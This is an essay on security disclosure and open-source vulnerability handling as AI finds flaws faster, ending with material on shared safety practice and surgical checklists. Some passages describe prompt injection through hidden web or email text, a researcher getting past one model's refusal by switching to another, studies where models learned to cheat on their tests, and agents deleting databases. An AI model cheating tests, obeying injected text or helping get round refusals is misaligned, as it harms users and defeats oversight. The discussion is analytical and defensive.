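In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described a flaw in OCaml software. According to Willison (2026), Madhavapeddy's website began to receive what looked like attempts to exploit the flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a patch publicly for discussion. Developers would normally expect a week or two to prepare a release. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), a record that appears to describe the same flaw, dates the private report to 11 August and the public patch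 to 14 August.

The ten minutes may be a coincidence, because the attempts used disguised slashes in web addresses to reach private files, which automated scanners try all the time. Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy's account of using AI agents to find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", which an attacker could have done before the patch was public. One model refused to help, so Madhavapeddy switched to another. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes a separate case, in which a researcher used language models to build an exploit in 30 minutes for a patched flaw in React, a popular web framework.

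These cases weaken the argument for waiting to publish a flaw's details after a patch is released. If users take 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to work out the flaw by studying the patch, withholding the details leaves attackers ten days to strike. If attackers need only half an hour, they have almost the full 30 days, and the wait mostly keeps information from defenders. Waiting can still slow attackers who are less capable or less patient, which may be why Anthropic has kept a wait, though a shorter one.

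Project Zero used to defend deadlines by saying that publishing a few unfixed flaws did little harm, because turning a report into a reliable attack took substantial further work. That argument is weaker now that AI agents can do some of the work. Willis called notices without details "an alert, not a blueprint", and an entry like "Apple, Image Codecs" does reveal much less than Madhavapeddy's agents had to work with. But it suggests where to look, so it may still help an attacker.

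Vendors can respond by shortening the time between patch and installation. They can prepare patches in private, send them out automatically, or switch off the affected feature while they work on a fix.

### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper to describe the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. He distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that somebody could develop without being given further details. An attention hazard arises when publicity points people to information already available. For instance, an al-Qaeda leader wrote in 1999 that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

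A warning can therefore do harm even if it leaves out every technical detail. Whoever has the information must judge that harm in advance, often alone, and others may have the same information.

Suppose 20 people all hold the same piece of harmful information, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if nobody is reckless or malicious, because the most optimistic person's judgement determines whether the information is published. The risk is smaller if their errors are linked. If all 20 follow the judgement of the same expert, who is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of publication is 5%.

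They discuss several remedies, each with a cost:

- The holders can talk first. This corrects some mistakes, but it requires them to find one another, and it may spread the item to people who did not have it.
- Each can be more cautious, knowing that others have probably decided to stay silent. To bring the group's risk down to 5%, each person would have to cut their own error rate from 5% to about 0.26%. People that cautious would also withhold many useful warnings.
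- They can agree to publish only with others' support. Requiring two of the 20 to favour publication reduces the risk from 64% to 26%, and requiring three reduces it to about 8%. Collecting opinions takes time, and the group may share a blind spot.
- They can leave the decision to one institution. That institution may be slow, or may suppress information because it is embarrassing.

The curse also works in reverse when a useful warning needs everyone's approval. If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking the warning, it will be blocked 64% of the time. A company that requires approval from lawyers, managers and press officers runs this risk. Asking for two or three independent opinions seems better than letting anyone publish or giving everyone a veto.

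### Harms without a patch

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers should not simply adopt the disclosure habits of software security. Publication favours defenders when attackers would have got the information anyway, when defenders can use it to find a solution, and when the solution spreads easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since one patch can reach millions of computers, but many harms from AI do not. For example, a method for imitating voices exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software patch cannot fix.

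AI agents have a weakness of this kind. According to The Next Web, language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, so they can treat text hidden in an email or a web page as a command. A company can block one such attack without fixing the weakness.

Some AI failures can be patched, as OpenAI showed with the strange tokens, though the patch may never reach models that people have already downloaded. Withholding may gain little time. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two researchers at Brown University released a similar model in August, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. The delay helped only if people used those months to prepare.

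Shevlane and Dafoe may also have been too optimistic about software. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) presents an article that warns of old systems whose makers no longer support them, and calls for governments, vendors and emergency services to coordinate disclosure. If much software has no patch either, caution makes sense there too. In both fields, describing the danger and the defence but withholding the instructions for causing harm is often a sensible compromise, though it works less well when an AI agent can reconstruct those instructions.

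### Openness and racing

Sharing can also affect how carefully companies build AI. Bostrom argued in a 2017 paper that openness about AI science and code brings benefits soon but may intensify a race later. A developer that is 12 months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe can stop to do that work and still keep its lead. If openness cuts the lead to three months, stopping for six would put the developer behind, so it may skip some of the safety work.

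In a related model, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that competing teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's progress. The model assumes that the first team to succeed wins outright and that safety work slows a team down. Real companies can share a market and may have to answer to regulators and customers.

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose, and a developer far ahead might instead use it to gain power. Openness lets outsiders check what developers are doing and can reduce what the winner gains, as Bostrom acknowledged. Bostrom also favoured openness about safety methods, which make careful work easier for everyone. Most incident reports reveal little that would help a rival build a more capable model, so the argument about racing is a weak reason to withhold them, though a stronger reason to withhold details of how a new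 model was trained.

### Public text as training data

Companies train language models on internet text, including discussions of how AI might deceive or harm people. Alex Turner suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that such text could teach models to behave that way. Early in 2025, researchers at Anthropic had trained models on invented documents about an AI that cheats on the tests used to score it. The models became more inclined to cheat, although further training removed the most serious behaviour.

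In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, changing only the training text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios that offered a good action and a bad one. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action, on topics the added documents covered and on other topics.

| Text about AI | Covered topics | Other topics |
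|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary web text made these models behave worse, since removing most of the discussion of AI helped. But adding millions of documents about bad behaviour had only a small effect on the topics they covered and none on other topics. After both versions were trained as assistants, the one that had been given those documents chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

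The effect may be weaker still in the models people use. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported testing Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model. The model did worse on similar questions after training on the documents about bad behaviour, but the difference mostly disappeared after training in reasoning. In realistic tests of AI agents, versions trained on good examples, bad examples or neither did about equally well. OpenAI left out its usual safety training and calls the results preliminary.

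This is a poor reason to keep quiet about AI failures. Developers can filter their training data or add better examples, and one commenter on Turner's post points out that wanting to filter text is no reason to avoid writing it. However, Tice and colleagues single out detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model work out when somebody is watching. People who publish such descriptions could mark them so that developers can leave them out of training.

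### Questions for someone with a sensitive finding

Suppose that a researcher discovers that text hidden in a web page can make a popular coding agent send its user's passwords to a stranger. The researcher could ask these questions in order:

1. Could anyone use the finding to cause harm on purpose? If not, publish a full account at once, without personal data. Here a thief could use it, so the researcher should go on to the next question.
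2. Is anyone using it already? If so, users need a warning within days, even without a fix. Project Zero and Anthropic both use a seven-day deadline for flaws under attack.
3. Who can fix it, and for how many people? The agent's developer should get a private report with everything needed to reproduce the attack. If other agents have the same weakness, their developers need the report too. If nobody can fix it, the report should go to whoever can limit the damage.
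4. What can users do in the meantime? They could keep passwords out of the agent's reach. The researcher can publish that advice early if it does not give away the method.
5. How much would the planned notice reveal? The researcher can give the draft to an AI agent on an isolated computer and ask it to reconstruct the attack. If it succeeds, attackers probably can too, and the notice should wait for the fix or say less.
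6. Do two other people agree? They should understand the subject, be able to keep a secret, and give their opinions before hearing the researcher's.
7. When will the details come out? The first report should give a date, such as 30 or 45 days later, and say what would justify an extension. Otherwise the vendor can keep the flaw secret simply by not replying.

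## Finding and fixing flaws in open-source software

Anyone can read the code of an open-source program, so a stranger who finds a flaw can often write the fix as well. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. In Raymond's longer version, if a project has enough testers and co-developers, they will understand almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds told him that the finder and the fixer are usually different people, and that finding the problem is the harder part.

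If Raymond is right, open code shortens the noticing, diagnosing and fixing stages of the response chain. But he was writing about bugs in general, and when the bug is a security flaw, some of the people reading the code are attackers.

### Why openness might make no difference

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions opening a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. His model uses the rule of thumb that if testers remove every bug they find in a large program, its failure rate after *t* hours of testing is about *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant, because they find the easy bugs first.

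Now suppose the owner hides the code, which makes each hour of searching 1/λ as productive for both testers and attackers. The testers' *t* hours count as *t*/λ, so they leave more flaws behind, and someone who could read the code would find them at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But the attackers cannot read it either, so they search at 1/λ of that speed and find flaws at a rate of *K*/*t*, the same rate as in the open program.

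The result depends on both sides gaining equally from the code, and Anderson thought the useful question was what makes those gains unequal in practice. The table uses invented figures: 10,000 hours of testing, *K* = 1, and λ = 5.

| Who reads the code | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 50,000 hours |
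| Attackers only | 2,000 hours |

A company with closed code and diligent in-house testers may be in the third row. An open project is in the fourth row, the worst one, if its users all assume that somebody else has checked the code.

The model also assumes that testers remove the flaws they find. If they only report the flaws and nobody fixes them, the testing does not make the program safer.

### What happened in real projects

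Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter published one of the best-known tests in 2006. They studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code, and traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years back to the versions that introduced them. About 62% were already there when the study period began. People reported these old flaws less often as the years passed, as one would expect if reviewers were using up the supply, but the process was slow, and half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years. The study shows that sustained review works, but it doesn't show that openness was responsible, because it had no closed system for comparison.

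In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams reported a result that fits Raymond's claim less well. In Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files that fewer had changed. The number of developers may not have caused the flaws, since files that many people change tend to be large, complicated and important, and important files probably attract more people looking for flaws. Still, people who edit a file don't necessarily review it, so the number of contributors is a poor measure of how well anyone has checked the code.

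Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, give more direct evidence of what happens when more people search for them. Thomas Maillart and colleagues analysed 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a programme before the returns fell. Newcomers with different skills kept finding flaws others had missed, so extra people did help. But researchers also tended to leave for newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remained. Widely used old code may therefore get the least attention, unless somebody pays for more.

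### Heartbleed

The best-known example of neglected old code is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts connections for a large share of websites. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still alive. It sent a short piece of text and the text's length, and the other computer sent the text back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was true. An attacker could send a single letter, claim it was 64,000 letters long, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

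The OpenSSL code containing the Heartbleed flaw was public from the end of 2011, and one of the project's own developers had reviewed it. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw only in the spring of 2014, when about half a million secure websites were open to attack. At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

Raymond's defenders can fairly reply that too few people were reading OpenSSL's code. But that reply makes his claim hard to refute, because any flaw that goes unnoticed for years can be explained the same way. Asking who has a reason to look is more useful. Heartbleed gave companies a reason, and within weeks more than a dozen had pledged about $3.9 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects.

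### When finding became cheap

AI models can now do much of the code review that people did not do for OpenSSL. Besides its work with Glasswing partners, Anthropic has used its models to search more than a thousand open-source projects for flaws. Its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629 of the flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the figures for May, which allow a comparison.

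| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of flaws with a patch doubled, the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched just over three of these flaws a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more.

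In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the usual 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who write fixes already had too much to do. The first reason can't explain much of the November figure. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws after more than five months.

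These counts are too high in some ways and too low in others. About 63% of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably wrong. The "confirmed" flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers will decline to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the faulty code. But Anthropic also misses some quiet fixes, and it has not yet had the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws. Firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route. The patches on the dashboard are those that projects have released, whether or not any user has installed them.

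In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches and suspected "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details, and he denied that its model, Mythos, finds flaws better than others do. Overloaded maintainers are enough to explain the missing patches, as several of his commenters pointed out. His complaint about the withheld details is stronger. For each unpublished finding, the dashboard lists a hash, a digital fingerprint that will let readers check later that Anthropic has not altered the description, but the hash doesn't show whether the finding matters. To judge that now, outsiders need a project that assesses its reports in public.

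### Curl's two floods

Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, is one such project. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), reports many billion installations in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. In September 2025, seven experienced maintainers were handling the three or four security reports the project received each week. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that somebody usually replied within an hour, but that deciding whether a report was correct took several people hours to days.

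Many of those reports were AI-written and worthless. One that Stenberg discusses in his slides named a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen, and included an invented session with a debugging tool. It was written politely and confidently, and the team still had to check it. Good reports were also arriving. In one week of December 2025, the team received six reports. Two were obvious junk and one identified a real flaw. AI tools had helped find all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

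The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. A bounty encourages people to send any report that might be accepted, while the maintainers do the work of checking them all. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes the same imbalance across many projects.

By April the junk reports had stopped. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Stenberg praising "really good security reports", nearly all made with AI's help. Ending the bounty may have driven away the worst reporters, but AI models also improved sharply in those months, and nobody can separate the two effects.

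Good reports exhausted the team more than bad ones, because the team could not dismiss them quickly. In May they arrived at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg saying that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his working hours. About ten reports a day came in over one October weekend and the days that followed, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took four hours to assess, assessment alone would occupy five people full-time.

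Ignoring the reports would be a mistake, though. One described a flaw so serious that curl brought its next release forward by a few weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, notes that curl had published only two other "high" severity flaws since 2021. Anthropic found this flaw, which is partly why curl joined the company's free scanning service for open-source projects.

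On 5 November the service sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one would have had curl replace correct code with code that contained the flaw it warned of. But 41 of the 45 (91%) pointed to a real problem, close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirm. The disagreement is about what counts as a vulnerability, and the maintainers accepted only 11% of the 45 as vulnerabilities. Curl is unusually well checked and had recently raised its own standard, so the share would probably be higher elsewhere. Even so, a headline count of thousands of "vulnerabilities" may include many that maintainers would not accept as such. Stenberg calls the findings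 trivial and may reconsider taking part.

Duplicate reports add to the workload. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Torvalds calling the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May, because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. This limits Raymond's many-eyes argument. Maillart and colleagues found that new people helped because they looked at code differently, and a thousand people running one model on the same code bring much less variety than a thousand people reading it themselves.

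### Asking the public to help

One of curl's responses was to become more open. Since 26 October it has asked people to post reports of low and medium severity on its public issue page, and it keeps only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) presents this as a survival measure in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Over 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be recognised as less than serious, so attackers gain little from reading them. Posting them publicly also lets strangers help assess the reports or write the fix.

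Volunteers have been picking up reported bugs and proposing fixes, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. He reports that more than 200 people had contributed code in 2026 by that date, more than in any earlier year, and that five of the newcomers had contributed ten or more changes each. He partly credits the public reports, which offer more places to start, but many of the newcomers also use AI tools, and the increase in contributions began before the policy did.

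This kind of help also creates work for maintainers. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing, and curl limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time, partly because some people submit AI-written changes that they do not seem to understand. Maintainers also have to consider that a helpful newcomer may be hostile, as happened with the xz compression library in 2024.

The extra help has not cleared the backlog. On 5 December the project had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication with its next release and 43 patches to adapt for older versions. Another 25 findings had just arrived from Anthropic, and the team postponed all of them until after the release, as Stenberg (2026) reports in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

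Other projects face the same problem. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites 88,601 newly published vulnerabilities in all software by 29 October, up 125% on the same date in 2025, and adds that the people handling them in open-source projects are mostly unpaid. Some projects have paused this work. After a summer break at curl, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency occurred. This suggests that much of the queue could wait, though three weeks without an emergency don't prove that pausing is safe.

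Large projects are affected too. Zorz describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming code changes were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. They named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work.

### Sending fixes instead of reports

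GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tried a different approach in a pilot with six projects. They cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 private reports, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps:

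1. A Microsoft model scanned the code.
2. GitHub's security staff removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a specific remedy, spending about two days on each project.
4. The maintainers received the report and the remedy together.

By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, and an unreleased fix does not protect users. The 56% fix rate is far higher than the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. Some of the difference is probably due to the method, but the six projects already had support from a GitHub security fund and received only about 16 reports each. No comparison group got the same findings without remedies, so it is unclear how much the method contributed.

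A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report. Checking findings can easily cost more than producing them. Stenberg cites an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost about $128,000.

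Yet the total amount of work is not enormous. If each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported took a full working day to deal with, one person would need about 23 years to get through them. IBM and Red Hat alone say they have assigned 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, their project for repairing open-source software. But the work is spread over 680 projects, and in each one only a few people both know the code well enough to judge a change and have the authority to release it. Those people need more time to learn to trust new engineers than companies need to hire them.

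Most funding so far has gone to things other than maintainers' time. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. The credits can be used to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay maintainers for their time.

Several new coalitions focus on fixing flaws. Infosecurity Magazine describes Akrites, a Linux Foundation group whose members each lend one to ten engineers. Anyone who reports a flaw to Akrites must also submit a patch. It received thousands of reports within two months, about 30% of them duplicates. The security company Chainguard started another coalition, Athena, which had processed, though not necessarily fixed, more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck warns that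 announcing such a project is much easier than disclosing flaws at scale.

Athena and Lightwell also differ from Akrites by protecting their own members or customers first. Athena gives its members privately repaired versions of software before the public learns of the flaw, and Lightwell exists mainly to serve Red Hat's customers. Flaws do get fixed this way, but as with other restricted sharing, outsiders have to wait and could be exposed by a leak.

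AI can write patches in addition to reporting flaws, but the results are uneven. Some of the patches that came with curl's 45 findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Zemlin says Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, was sceptical at first and now considers some AI patches "pretty good". Microsoft found that 67.9% of its AI agent's changes succeeded in one set of ordinary programming tasks, compared with 87.1% of its staff's, although the agent tended to get smaller tasks.

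OpenAI's Patch the Planet has had a larger trial. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes it as part of a wider security programme. The security company Trail of Bits keeps the project's public count, which lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 code bases. Fixes have been accepted for 466 of these (23%) and proposed for another 213. The count includes minor bugs and reports that maintainers closed, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

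Flaws are fixed much faster when the finder owns the code. In the first three weeks that an Anthropic tool for businesses was available, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes this speed mostly to the businesses fixing their own code, without relying on volunteers or a disclosure process. Mozilla, whose paid staff maintain the open-source browser Firefox, fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos. Firefox is as open as curl, so the code's openness does not itself slow fixing.

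### Flaws in AI models

Much of this applies directly to the software around AI models, which is ordinary code and can be patched like any other. Trail of Bits lists dozens of flaws in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, and the GitHub pilot included AutoGPT, a tool for building AI agents.

Flaws in the model itself can't be fixed with a small edit like the two-line change that closed the gap in OpenSSL. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model, but nobody can find a fault by reading through billions of numbers. When someone finds a prompt that makes a model misbehave, the developer can train it to refuse that prompt and still leave many variations that work. Retraining may also change behaviour elsewhere, so the developer has to repeat many other tests.

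The lesson about reports does carry over to AI. Developers and outsiders can now generate huge numbers of model failures, so one good account of what those failures have in common may help more than another thousand examples. A useful report would include a test that anyone can rerun, group all the prompts that exploit the same weakness, and propose a remedy. For many weaknesses, the remedy will have to be outside the model, such as a limit on what an agent may delete.

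Anderson assumes that somebody removes the flaws that testing reveals, which is why testing makes a program safer. This assumption matters most here because a model may have a weakness that nobody knows how to remove. More testers can then measure the weakness and warn people about it, but attackers will find it just as easily as before.

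## Turning lessons into shared practice that others adopt

People who use a model often have to add safeguards around it themselves. Few have time to work these out alone, so they need other people's lessons in a form they can apply.

### From a lesson to a habit

The database deletions of 2025 and 2026 taught a simple lesson, which is to keep a backup that the agent cannot reach. Turning it into a habit takes four steps:

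1. Write it down. Somebody turns the story into an instruction, such as "store one backup under an account whose password the agent does not have". A reader can check whether they have done this, but nobody can check whether they have been "careful with agents".
2. Test it. Somebody tries the measure against the failure it should prevent, as Kaya and colleagues did when they ran typical mistakes against the vendors' minimum backup.
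3. Keep it current. A named person reviews the instruction when models or tools change, and withdraws it if it stops working.
4. Get it used. People may read the instruction in a guide, see it as a prompt when they are about to act, or receive it as a product's default setting. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a default, so it protects customers who have never read any advice.

Specialists benefit from a full account of a danger, but busy people need something shorter. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States wrote a detailed report on the risks of AI agents. The NCSC then published a summary for organisations that want to use them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Among other risks, the NCSC warns about agents with overly broad access to other systems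 and data.

### What the repositories offer

Five public resources cover much of the advice on AI safety and security. The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks and has a companion catalogue of mitigations. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a volunteer foundation that works on software security, publishes "top ten" lists. NIST has a framework for managing AI risk, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away Inspect, a program for testing models.

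| Resource | What a user gets | What its maintainers can observe |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | More than a thousand risks from published frameworks, and 831 mitigations from 13 documents | How often documents recommend a measure |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' methods, countermeasures and case studies | Which methods attackers and researchers have used |
| OWASP lists | Ten leading risks for a type of system, with advice on each | What contributing experts consider most serious |
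| NIST framework | A process for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, with over 200 suggested actions for generative AI | Accounts from organisations that choose to describe their use |
| Inspect | Software and ready-made tests | Downloads, and how models score |

None of the five appears to have measured whether its users suffer fewer failures. Inspect comes closest, because a developer can run the same test with and without a safeguard. But a better test score may not carry over to real use. The 831 mitigations are useful to someone who wants to know the options, but a measure may be untested even if all thirteen documents recommend it.

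The OWASP lists show how little a correct warning may achieve. Since 2023 they have included "excessive agency", meaning giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. More than two years later, the PocketOS agent found a token with authority over the whole account. A tool that scans a company's files could find forgotten tokens in a way that a published list cannot, and a host could reduce the risk by issuing only tokens with narrow permissions by default.

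The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked an open, curated hub of AI security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness, but it did not make their top ten for importance. That seems reasonable, since a hub is cheap but leaves most of the work to its users. Gekker and colleagues note that distribution, integration, cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay adoption even when a fix exists.

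A hub also cannot help much when experts disagree about the advice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of problem: those where scientists have not reached a consensus, those where new AI practices clash with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. Better distribution mainly helps with the third kind, such as developers' uneven adoption of model cards.

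### A checklist in eight hospitals

Medicine has tested the effect of shared practice much more thoroughly. In 2008 the World Health Organization turned its guidelines on safe surgery into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items concern equipment or drugs, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others concern communication, such as having everyone give their name and role and having the surgeon describe what might go wrong.

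Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterward. Each hospital had a local project leader, support from its management and a trained, full-time data collector, and the researchers visited every site. Introducing the checklist took between a week and a month.

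The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share who had a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so more than four in ten patients still missed at least one, even with all this support.

The results for individual hospitals are harder to interpret. At one of them, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. This hospital treated about 9% of the patients but accounted for over a third of the total improvement. The likely reason is plain, because correct use of antibiotics there rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. (The overall result remained significant when the researchers left out any single hospital.)

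At another hospital, in a high-income country, teams had already carried out all six measures for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have caused the drop, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal briefings before, but a change unrelated to the checklist may also have contributed. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group because they thought staff moving between operating rooms would spread the checklist to it. They argued that a gradual trend was unlikely to produce such a large change in under a year.

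Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up nationwide programmes when the study of the surgical safety checklist appeared, according to Harvard University's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, urged other countries to act without delay.

### No clear gain in Ontario

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. In a study published in 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

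| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Size before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,360 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Support for staff | Local leader, training and visits | Varied by hospital |
| Source of the data | Trained collectors and clinical teams | Administrative records |

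Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a benefit like the one in the eight hospitals. Its results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, argued in an accompanying editorial that Ontario's surgical teams had most likely not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but it is easier for a team to tick a box than to have the conversation the box is meant to record. Other research makes his explanation plausible. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* cites earlier studies in which teams knew about the checklist but often did not follow it, most commonly because individual members, particularly senior doctors, resisted.

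There are other possible reasons. Ontario's patients were already less likely to die than those in the eight-hospital study, so there was less room for improvement. Even in that study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in high-income countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. Administrative records also miss some complications that a trained observer would notice, and three months may be too short for a new routine to settle in.

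Training doesn't guarantee success either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. Across 6,935 operations, deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0% and wound infections from 3.1% to 3.0%. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the researchers looked at seven kinds of surgery separately, so one striking result could be luck.

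Most of this research, like the original study, is weak because it did not assign the checklist at random. None of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* did so. In a stronger Norwegian trial, published in 2015, surgical departments at two hospitals started using the checklist one after another in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been chance.

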